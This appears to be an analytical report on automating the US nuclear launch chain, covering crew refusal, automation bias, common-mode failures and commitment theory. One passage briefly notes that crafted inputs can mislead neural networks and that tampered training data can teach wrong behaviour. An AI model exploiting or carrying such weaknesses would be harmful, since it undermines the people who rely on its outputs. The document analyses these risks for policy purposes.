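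This account rests almost entirely on one man's memory of events half a century earlier. Bassett had died by the time it appeared, no public document confirms it, and other veterans of the missile force told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that they did not believe it. If it is true, it is the best example of a crew catching an order that had passed authentication. But Bassett relied mainly on the rule that no launch should happen below the highest alert level, which a machine could also apply. Bassett also telephoned headquarters to demand an explanation, which a simple machine would not have done. In Bordne's telling, though, the lieutenant did not do so either and was ready to fire on the same message.

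### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile officer. He stayed after class to ask how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that checks would prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

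The Air Force took Hering off the course. He appealed for two years, lost, and had to leave the service. He had asked how he would know that an order was lawful, and according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". His oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, and he told the appeal board that he could not be sure of keeping it without a way to tell which orders were lawful.

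He wanted to be able to obey in good conscience and was not announcing that he would refuse, but the Air Force treated even that wish as disqualifying. Its position was harsh but consistent, since it wanted a missile officer to check the codes and then act. If asking the question ends a career in training, the officers most likely to refuse never reach a launch control centre, which reduces the number of crews who would ever refuse.

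Decades later Hering told Slate that he would ask the question again. He also said, "Perhaps I was not a good match for duty as a missile launch officer."

### What law and training ask of crews

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but the penalties for getting this wrong are unequal. Knight-Boyle notes that disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. The rules for courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and anyone who disobeys it bears the risk of being mistaken.

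That exception is of little use to missile officers, whose orders don't explain why they were given. The same strike plan could be lawful as a response to a nuclear attack but a crime if unprovoked. Knight-Boyle concludes that crews therefore have to trust that their superiors have judged its legality.

Launch officers are also trained to carry out orders without questioning them. Blair, a former launch officer, writes that a typical missile officer conducts hundreds of mock launches. He and his crewmate knew the procedure by heart. At the end of their training they signed documents declaring that they were willing, without reservation, to fire. He told Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, that there was "really no latitude to question an order".

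Blair also describes receiving a real order to prepare to fire, which the Pentagon sent in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. His crew carried out every step, taking out their keys and codes, strapping themselves in and waiting. Blair briefly wondered about President Nixon's state of mind as the Watergate scandal closed in. He later learned that Nixon had gone to bed drunk and that a group of officials had ordered the worldwide alert without him. An alert is much less serious than a launch, and this is one man's recollection, but it shows a crew member privately doubting the president and being unable to do anything useful with that doubt.

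### What the generals promised in 2017

In November 2017, after President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. It was the first by that committee or its House counterpart since 1976. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told the senators that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). He said a nuclear order had to meet the same legal tests as any other: military necessity, a distinction between soldiers and civilians, and harm in proportion to the military purpose.

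PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Senator Benjamin Cardin asked Kehler whether the head of Strategic Command could refuse the president, and Kehler agreed that he could. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen after a commander told the president that he was not ready to proceed. Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

Four days later his successor, General John Hyten, made the matter sound simpler. At the Halifax International Security Forum (2017), he said that he would tell the president if an order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he added. Hyten described a president who takes advice, and did not say what he would do if the president repeated the order.

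Neither general was talking about missile crews. Kehler's written statement said that senior leaders had a duty to resolve legal doubts for the crews, who must have "complete confidence" that somebody had already applied the highest legal standards. He also warned that conflicting signals could confuse or paralyse the force at a critical moment. His testimony is therefore an argument for senior leaders refusing orders and, for the same reasons, against crews doing so.

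Blair objected in Arms Control Today that both men had claimed a right to refuse only an illegal order, so a disastrous but lawful one would go ahead. Military lawyers have also approved the prepared strike plans in advance for use in certain circumstances, which makes it harder for an officer to object to one on legal grounds. As an example of what the legal tests might allow, Greg Weaver, a former official who knows the launch system well, told Knight-Boyle that he would consider a strike proportionate if it killed seven million Russian civilians but could be shown to save 170 million Americans.

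### Two votes out of five

If some missile officers refused to launch, the effect would depend on the voting rule, under which any two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews can launch its missiles. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the second vote could also come from an airborne command post.

No measured refusal rate for real crews seems to be public, but there is a famous fictional one. In the film *WarGames*, 22 percent of missile crews fail to launch in a secret test, and the military responds by handing the job to a computer, according to TrailerAddict. If each of five crews refuses with probability 0.22, independently of the others, the squadron fails to fire only when all five refuse or when exactly four do:

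*chance of firing = 1 − 0.22⁵ − 5 × 0.78 × 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.990*

The squadron fires 99 percent of the time, so out of 400 missiles, an average of about four would not launch. Under the real voting rule, replacing the crews would therefore have raised the film's generals' chance of firing by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, the crews are hardly a safeguard, because about 69 percent of them would have to refuse before a squadron had an even chance of not firing.

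The assumption that crews decide independently matters a great deal. Crews go through the same training and follow the same news, so whatever makes one doubt an order may well make the others doubt it too. If all five always made the same choice, the squadron would fire only 78 percent of the time. A partial correlation is more realistic. For example, if four orders in five look normal and each crew refuses those 10 percent of the time, while one in five looks strange and each crew refuses it 70 percent of the time, the average refusal rate is still 22 percent, but the squadron fires about 89 percent of the time. Nearly all the failures occur with the strange orders, more than half of which are not carried out.

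Shared doubt could therefore make crews a real check, provided the orders that look strange are the bad ones. A launch order on a quiet day would look strange and deserve suspicion. But a mistaken order during a crisis would look normal, as would one based on a false alarm if the crews had been on alert for days. A genuine order after a surprise attack might look as strange as any other.

A crew may also be able to delay a launch that it cannot prevent. The Air Force has a provision for overriding a control centre that "attempts to inhibit an authorized launch", which implies that a single centre can at least try, though Wiese does not say how long the attempt would delay the missiles. If every crew that refused an order also tried to inhibit the launch, at least one of the five would do so in 71 percent of cases (1 − 0.78⁵). About 70 percent of orders would then go through late, and 1 percent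 would fail.

The value of such a delay depends on why the president gave the order. In a launch under attack, the squadron could lose its missiles after even a short delay. If the president had ordered a strike when no attack was under way, the missiles would be in no danger and would launch a little later, so the delay would help only if someone higher in the chain used it to cancel the order. A crew's power to delay interferes most with the orders that depend on speed, which are also the ones most likely to result from a false warning.

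### The trouble with refusing blind

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who testified alongside Kehler, made the best general case for keeping people in the chain. He said that it had been technically possible for decades to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, and that every generation of leaders had thought this extremely foolish. He argued that people bring risks but also a chance to reduce risks. He divided the system into hardware, software (rules and procedures) and "wetware" (people), and thought that the people would matter most in the end. An officer might notice something that the rules don't cover because whoever wrote them didn't foresee it.

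This argument is strong where people have information and weak where they have none. Let *p* be the chance that an order is bad, *B* the benefit of stopping a bad order and *C* the cost of stopping a sound one. If crews refuse bad orders at rate *b* and sound orders at rate *s*, their discretion is worth

*b × p × B − s × (1 − p) × C*

A crew that cannot tell the two kinds of order apart refuses both at the same rate, *r*, so the expression becomes *r* × [*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*]. The sign of the bracket does not depend on *r*, so there is no case for occasional blind refusal. If blind refusal does more good than harm, refusing every order would do more good still, and if it does more harm than good, crews should never refuse.

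Some people accept the first conclusion. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article, urges anyone with a launch key never to turn it, because he believes that any nuclear launch is genocidal and that retaliation saves nobody once deterrence has failed. Hering told Rosenbaum he agreed. On this view, a crew does not need to know the reason for an order, because no reason would be good enough. The objection is that the threat of retaliation may prevent an attack, and an enemy who expected every crew to refuse would have less to fear. Blair's instructors told him that officers' willingness to turn their keys was crucial to deterrence.

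Crews could exercise useful discretion with only limited information. According to Blair, if a launch order reached a submarine without any earlier rise in the alert level, the boat would surface to confirm that the order was valid. The captain would only have to notice that the order did not fit the circumstances, as Bassett is said to have done, without assessing the president's reasons. But because this check follows a rule, designers could also build it into an automated chain, provided the machine could wait for an answer.

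Discretion is also dangerous, because an officer who is free to depart from instructions may do something nobody ordered. Blair told Rosenbaum that as a missile officer he had worked out a way to launch missiles without authorisation. The Slate article gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another, and by Blair's own account his crew controlled 50, so the claim needs some caution. Higher up, the danger came from authority that presidents had delegated. One of Blair's former superiors told him of having had enough discretion during the Cold War to order an all-out nuclear attack. The Clinton administration withdrew such authority in about 1993.

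Crews can also make ordinary mistakes. Blair notes that a crew entering one wrong digit could select a different war plan and hit Moscow instead of remote missile sites in Siberia. A machine that copied the digits straight from the message would remove that risk. Feaver described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or understand. Reviews of the American system have found such workarounds. Keeping people in the chain therefore does not guarantee that they will perform the checks the designers expected.

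### Where a refusal could stop a strike

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the person knows, and on whether anybody else can do the job instead.

| Who refuses | What they know | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers on the president's call | The warning data and the president's reasons | May change the president's mind, but cannot block the order |
| Officers in the Pentagon command centre | What they hear on the call | Nothing goes out unless another command post sends it |
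| Strategic Command, once the message has gone | The warning data and the order | Can send a cancellation, which would probably arrive too late |
| A submarine officer | The message and the current alert level | May keep the whole boat from firing |
| A Minuteman crew | The message and the current alert level | Very little, because two other crews are enough |

Among the crews, refusal would matter most on a submarine, because there is no second crew to override the first, and Blair's figures imply that one boat carries about 100 warheads. The Air Force, by contrast, designed the Minuteman system so that refusals would not matter. Launching a submarine's missiles reportedly requires four people. If each independently refused 22 percent of the time, all four would cooperate only 37 percent of the time (0.78⁴). That figure is probably much too low, since the captain could presumably replace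 an officer who refused, and four people who live and train together are unlikely to decide independently.

The best place to stop an order is the Pentagon command centre, because its officers have followed the president's conversation with the advisers and the crews can do nothing until the centre sends the order. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine the officers answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss", though he conceded that it was possible in theory. They would have plenty of time to object if there were no warning of an attack, but only about a minute if missiles were on the way. A refusal might not be final, because Strategic Command and other command posts also hold the codes needed to issue a valid order, and the president could try one of them.

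A commander outside the direct path of the order is much less able to stop it. The Pentagon sends the order directly to the crews, and Strategic Command receives it at the same time. Blair thought a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly come too late. But if Strategic Command has taken over from the Pentagon centre, it can decline to send the order.

Some officials have tried to add themselves to the chain informally, as Schlesinger did in 1974. According to Knight-Boyle, around the time of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, General Milley advised officers in the command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. They had no obligation to call, and Milley might have had no lawful way to stop the order if they did. Knight-Boyle quotes the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who call a safeguard that depends on military disobedience without clear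 legal backing "unreliable". Blair adds that such a safeguard, to the extent that it worked, would weaken civilian control of the military, one of the main reasons for giving the decision to the president alone.

As a remedy, Blair proposed that any order for the first use of nuclear weapons should pass through the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command before it reached the crews. Those officials would know why the president had given the order and could hold it back.

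Which steps are automated therefore matters more than how many. Replacing the Minuteman officers would remove people who cannot judge an order and can rarely stop one, though it would also remove any chance that they would refuse together. Automating the command centre's work, so that the president's choice went straight to the crews as a finished message, would save about two minutes in Blair's timeline. But it would also remove the last people who both know something about the reasons for an order and can stop it from going out.

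## How do automated chains fail?

When a missile officer misreads a code, the mistake usually stays in that officer's control centre. Automation would prevent many such mistakes, but it would also introduce faults that are rarer but spread further, and it would make the remaining people less attentive.

The best nuclear evidence on how automated chains fail is a 2010 fault that cut missile crews off from 50 missiles. Most of the other evidence comes from fighter aircraft, air-defence batteries and experiments on volunteers, so it applies to launch orders only by analogy.

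### One fault, fifty missiles

On 23 October 2010, a missile squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with its 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The squadron's five launch control centres share a network and take turns checking the missiles' status. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". The queries then blocked one another, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compared to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. They switched control of all 50 missiles to a single centre.

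This was a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many parts of a system at once. The two-vote rule protects a squadron against losing some of its crews, but it did not help here because all five crews depended on the same network.

John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, said that in 300 day-long shifts he had seen a single missile drop out "maybe three or four times", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If he was watching the usual ten missiles, each had about a one in 1,000 chance of dropping out on a given day. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all 50 on the same day would be about one in 10¹⁵⁰. Yet it happened, and Air Force experts thought similar faults had occurred at two other missile bases in the late 1990s. Records of individual failures are therefore of very little use for estimating how often a whole squadron will fail.

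Accounts differ on how serious the incident was. The Air Force said that it could have launched the missiles throughout, and officials pointed to the aircraft that can send the launch command by radio. The radio link is a diverse backup, since a fault in the cable network would not affect it. But the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Loss of Control* states that for nearly an hour the crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised attempt to launch. The Air Force said there was never any danger of such an attempt. If both are right, the crews temporarily lost one safeguard against unauthorised launch, but other safeguards kept the missiles safe that morning.

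A software fault can also make several machines fail at once, even when no cable connects them. In February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the F-22's first overseas deployment. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), a fault crippled their navigation and hindered their communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots tried restarting their systems in the air, without success, and tanker aircraft helped the fighters back to Hawaii. Don Shepperd, a retired general, told CNN that somebody had made an error in "a couple lines of the code", according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but would not discuss the date line. Sources disagree on whether six or 12 aircraft turned back.

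The tankers helped because they did not share the fault, whereas more F-22s would have been running the same program. Engineers corrected the software in about two days, and the Air Force began fixing roughly 87 jets. It could find the fault because it could fly the aircraft somewhere new. Nobody can test a launch program by sending a real launch order across a network damaged by nuclear explosions, so a similar fault might stay hidden until the program was used in a nuclear war.

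### Fewer errors, all at once

Suppose that 100 crews receive a message, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of mishandling it. Suppose instead that one program is installed at all 100 sites, with a 0.1 percent chance of mishandling the message at all of them at once.

| | 100 independent crews | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites in error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one site errs | 63% | 0.1% |
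| Chance that ten or more sites err | About 1 in 13 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The program makes a tenth as many errors as the crews on average, but when it fails, it fails at every site at once. The crews look better at carrying out a genuine order. They would typically fail to launch from a site or two, which hardly weakens the retaliation, while the program has a one in a thousand chance of launching nothing. But the program seems far better at rejecting a false order, because a single mistaken launch would be a disaster and the crews would produce at least one 63 percent of the time.

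That second comparison leaves out voting. If the crews were grouped into 20 squadrons of five, with two votes required to launch, each squadron would fire on about one in a thousand false orders. That equals the program's error rate, so on average the same number of squadrons would fire by mistake under either arrangement. But the crews would have a 2 percent chance of some mistaken launch, nearly always by one squadron, while the program would have a 0.1 percent chance of launching all 20. It is not obvious which is worse. If a country hit by one squadron's missiles would respond with everything it had, the program's lower chance of any launch might matter more. But one squadron would fire only 50 missiles, and the war might still end before the rest were used.

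Real crews share training and equipment, so their true chance of a mass failure is much higher than the chance given in the table, though nobody can say by how much.

Engineers usually guard against common-mode failure with diversity. Two teams could write separate programs, and the equipment could launch only if both accepted the order. As with two officers who must agree, the pair would let false orders through far less often than a single program would, but would block genuine ones about twice as often. The programs' errors might also not be independent, since two teams working from the same specification could misread the same sentence.

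Self-repairing networks are another possible safeguard. At Warren, software that detected a centre transmitting out of turn might have disconnected it within seconds. But the repair software would presumably run on every part of the network and could fail everywhere at once. It might also disconnect a working centre by mistake, which is the danger Hays saw in automatic rerouting. A cautious design would let the software disconnect one centre automatically but require a person to approve any further disconnections.

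### When one step sets off the next

Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one step leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and highly complex will inevitably have accidents, which he called "normal accidents". Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that these two properties require conflicting kinds of authority. Tight coupling requires central authority because a small mishap can grow too fast for local people to coordinate a response, but complexity requires local authority because only the people on the spot may understand what has gone wrong.

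The Patriot air-defence system shows how coupling can change the meaning of an order. In its automatic mode, Patriot finds, classifies and fires at targets by itself unless a person intervenes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby to get a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later study of the shootings, describes what happened next.

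Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion wanted to prepare to fire, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and only the standby setting had kept them from firing. Once the order took the launchers off standby, the first available one fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

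The standby setting was a sensible safeguard, but it turned a routine preparatory order into the order to fire. The same could happen in a launch chain as machines take over its later steps. At present, sending an emergency action message starts a process that crews must complete. If everything after transmission were automatic, pressing "send" would launch the missiles, but an officer who had learned the old procedure might still think it only passed on a message. Designers could reduce this danger by renaming and redesigning the controls whenever they automate a later step, and by retraining their users.

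In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to test Perrow's theory against the more hopeful theory of high-reliability organisations, and found more support for Perrow's. Much of the nuclear evidence, though, concerns warning systems. Ding cites a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Neither fault was remarkable alone, and it would have been hard to predict them occurring together.

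Perrow's argument fits the transmission chain less well than it fits early warning. The chain is tightly coupled, but passing a fixed message through a fixed series of checks is not very complex. A simple automated chain might be fast without being especially prone to strange combinations of faults. Adding software that reroutes messages, repairs the network and looks for suspicious traffic would make the chain faster but also more complex, so Perrow's argument would apply more strongly. This is a reason to keep automation in the chain simple, even where more complex software would usually perform better.

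Scholars of high-reliability organisations reply that accidents are not inevitable. Aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres run dangerous, complicated systems with very few disasters. These organisations defer to experienced people whatever their rank, study small failures before they grow, and shift authority between the centre and the front line as circumstances require. The nuclear forces have also gone decades without an accidental launch, which is some evidence for the scholars' view.

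This reply is harder to extend to an automated launch chain. These organisations are reliable partly because experienced operators can depart from procedure when it is about to cause harm, an option that rigid execution removes by design. They also learn from constant practice. A carrier may launch aircraft every day, while nobody has ever sent a launch order in a nuclear war. Ding points out that many of the military operations behind the theory protected safety from competing goals. In a force that must be able to fire within minutes, safety competes with the need for speed.

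Ding offers a third explanation, that many accidents begin years earlier, when contractors write software with little help from the people who will use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the system's clock lost accuracy when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Perrow's theory does not explain this well, because the fault was understood and foreseeable. Better discipline in the battery would not have fixed it either.

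This is encouraging in one way, since the Air Force could involve missile crews in designing launch software from the start. Crews could tell programmers how they really use the equipment, including any shortcuts, but not how they would use it in a nuclear war, because they do not know.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It matters most in designs that automate a check but leave a person to confirm the result. Suppose a computer, rather than the missile officers, compared the codes in an order and displayed "valid", and the officers then turned their keys. The officers would still be in the loop, but they might contribute very little.

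Something like this happened in the Tornado shooting. Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British inquiry quoted by Ding found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley writes that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, shortened their training after the 1991 war, and relied on "rote drills". The general who commissioned Hawley's study asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Missile officers also work long, monotonous shifts in which they might suddenly have to act, though none has yet received a real launch order.

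Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so this was not only hindsight. The Patriot shootings are still only an analogy for launch orders. A Patriot crew has to decide what an object in the sky is, which is harder than checking whether two codes match, and a computer is far less likely to get the code check wrong.

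Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how strong the bias is. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a study of 80 students on a flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to respond to the map and gauges. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the instruments never were.

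Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the aid gave a false instruction while the instruments on the screen in front of the students showed the correct answer. The students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions.

The best argument for the aid comes from the same experiment. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events where it was right. By these figures, an aid would be worth having as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. But that calculation treats all errors as equal, and in a launch chain they would not be. The students who supervised the aid also did hardly any better than it would have done alone, since it was right 88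 percent of the time.

The two-person rule may not solve the problem, because a second officer may not catch what the first one missed. Skitka tested 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the automated aid made no difference, and neither did telling students that they had to check. Only explaining automation bias to them beforehand helped. It reduced the average number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

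The result suggests that two people looking at the same screen are not two independent checks, although the participants were students earning course credit rather than missile officers, and the second student in each pair was also busy with multiplication problems. The two-person rule would still stop one officer from launching alone. To catch a machine's mistake as well, at least one officer would probably have to compare the codes before seeing the computer's answer.

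Later studies used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with a few seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people rely on it more, although the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

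Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report the most hopeful result in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and to 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians.

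Military training may explain the gap, but the study could not show that it did. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, so they had less reason to take advice, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The experiment did not measure whether cadets would miss a problem that the machine did not flag, which was the error that Skitka's training did not reduce.

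Distrust of machines was the more common problem in both groups. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of the rounds and civilians in 45 percent. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. They shot it down and killed 290 people. Ding partly blames a confusing display, which left the operators to work out changes in altitude themselves. In a launch chain, the equivalent would be a failure of "always", in which officers saw a correct "valid" signal and did not act on it.

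Full automation avoids both the problem of people trusting the machine too much and that of people trusting it too little, because the machine checks the codes and proceeds without them. This is an advantage over a design in which people confirm a result they cannot assess, but full automation also makes any fault in the checking program final.

### A false order on a trusted relay

The faults so far have been accidents, but an attacker or an insider might also get a false or altered order into the chain. Authentication exists to stop this, and a well-designed machine would probably apply it more consistently than a person. But if a false order did pass the checks, automation would make the consequences worse, because a relay that sends every accepted message to every launcher within seconds would do the same with the false order.

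A human chain is less certain to carry out an order, which helps when the order is false. Crews who hesitated or queried it, as Bassett reportedly did on Okinawa, would not be a dependable safeguard, but they would give officers elsewhere time to discover that nobody had sent it. In an exercise that Blair described, Strategic Command mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one, but people still had to act on the message before any missiles could be launched.

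The Warren incident shows how long it can take to tell a fault from an attack. The spokesman said that the crews had been getting "unverifiable info", so the Air Force sent security teams to inspect all 50 silos, which took several hours. The Air Force found no sign of tampering, and the delay did no harm because nothing was about to launch. An automated relay that had accepted a false order would leave no time for such a check unless its designers had built in a delay.

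Machine learning would add its own weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that carefully made false data could cause neural networks to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that there was no known solution. Someone who tampered with the training data could also teach a system the wrong behaviour. Horowitz and colleagues concluded that the technology was not mature enough to handle nuclear operations without human control. AI has advanced greatly since then, but a check that compares two codes still can't be misled in this way, because it doesn't learn.

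Supporters of automation can answer that people are a security risk too, and that replacing crews with machines would leave fewer people able to launch a weapon without authority or help someone else do so. As an invented example, suppose 200 officers each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of attempting this. The chance of at least one attempt would be about 0.2 percent a year. If ten equally trustworthy engineers maintained an automated system instead, the chance would fall to about 0.01 percent.

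The two-person and two-vote rules limit what one rogue officer can do, but an engineer who could change the shared program might affect the whole force. To keep the benefit of having fewer insiders, the designers would have to apply the two-person rule to the engineers too, so that nobody could alter the program alone. They would also need to divide the force among systems with separate software, maintained by separate teams. That would limit the damage from one bad change, but it would require more engineers and give up some of the uniformity that automation was supposed to provide.

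## Why would a state want a chain that nobody can stop?

A state might accept the dangers of an automated chain because a launch that nobody can stop is a more convincing threat. An enemy who knows a person could still halt the launch may gamble that someone will. This argument comes from bargaining theory and is much older than the software that might now put it into practice.

### The steering wheel

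In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both may die. Each wants the other to believe that he will keep going, but each knows that the other would rather lose than die. A driver can make his threat believable by tearing off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash. Horowitz and colleagues take this image from *On Escalation*, a 1965 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, while *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling.

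In extracts published by the Hudson Institute, Kahn used "rationality of irrationality" as a general name for such tactics. Acting irrationally, or making others expect it, can be an advantage. But it shocked him that some people saw a humanitarian value in planning only for all-out nuclear war, on the theory that this would make war unthinkable.

In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why nuclear states have the driver's problem. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would fire missiles at Russia to defend France. A country that left itself no choice about carrying out such a threat might never have to. Generals have long done something similar by burning the bridge behind their own army, which leaves the enemy to decide whether there will be a fight.

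Schelling's two conditions were that the other side understand exactly what would set off the response and that it be in control of its own actions. He also doubted that a government like the American one could make such an arrangement believable, because the Soviets would expect it to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance".

Leaders have claimed they would have no choice but to launch, even though no machine bound them and they could still have changed their minds. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev did not yet have missiles that could hit Washington. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from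 Cuba at a country in the Americas with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. This conflicted with his policy of fitting the response to the attack, but Schelling thought that announcing it made all-out war somewhat more likely after a single explosion.

Another option was to give the weapons to someone less hesitant. Schelling mentions French commentators who wanted the law to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. A computer reduces the risk of hesitation more than any officer could. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

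Automating only the transmission chain would not commit a country to launching its missiles. The crews could no longer refuse an order, but the president would still decide whether to give one, so an enemy who doubts the president's nerve would be no more frightened than before. The crews also give an enemy little reason for doubt at present, since any two crews in a Minuteman squadron can launch its missiles. To commit the country, a leader would have to give the order in advance, tie it to something a machine can detect, and keep no way of cancelling it. An unstoppable transmission chain is therefore necessary for such a threat, but not sufficient.

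### Throwing away software

In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver sees it happen. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is mostly software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. A state that automated its response but could not prove it would lose the ability to back down without giving its adversary any new reason to do so.

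Even publishing the program would not prove much, because a rival could not be sure that the published version was the one running, or that it had no hidden override. Engineers can also restore deleted software from a copy in minutes, whereas rebuilding a bridge takes weeks. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are very unlikely to share their code anyway, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

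They suggest several ways a state could partly convince its rivals that the system works and is switched on. It could test the system where others can see it, though a test shows only that the machine can launch a missile, not that anyone has left it on. Its leader could announce publicly that the system is on, which would damage his reputation somewhat if he were lying, or could tell rival governments in private. The rivals' own spies might also confirm it.

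Schwartz and Horowitz argue that partial belief may be enough, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a country would gain *g* by crossing a red line unpunished and lose *L* if the threat came true. It should back down if it thinks the chance of punishment is higher than

*g / (g + L)*

If the loss from retaliation would be 20 times the gain from attacking, a chance of retaliation of about 5 percent is enough to deter an attack. Suppose the country considering the attack thinks that a human leader would fire back 4 percent of the time and a machine 95 percent of the time, and that there is a one-in-five chance the machine is on. It would put the overall chance of retaliation at 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 22 percent. The claim that the machine is on would therefore deter the country even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

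But if a doubtful claim works this well, a state can make the claim without building the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this incentive to bluff. Rivals would know about it too and would discount the claim, perhaps almost entirely.

Automatic threats are easiest to believe when they are mild. In Schelling's example, soldiers take a tank to control a riot, but its guns are so destructive that the crowd doesn't believe they will fire them. A slightly electrified bumper protects the tank better. An accidental shock would do little harm, so the crowd believes that the soldiers have left the current on. An accidental nuclear launch would do so much harm that there is strong reason to think the owner of an automatic launch system has kept a way to stop it.

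### An experiment on British voters and politicians

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (published in the journal *International Organization*). They chose an openly aggressive threat because many of their colleagues doubt that nuclear threats are useful for anything except self-defence.

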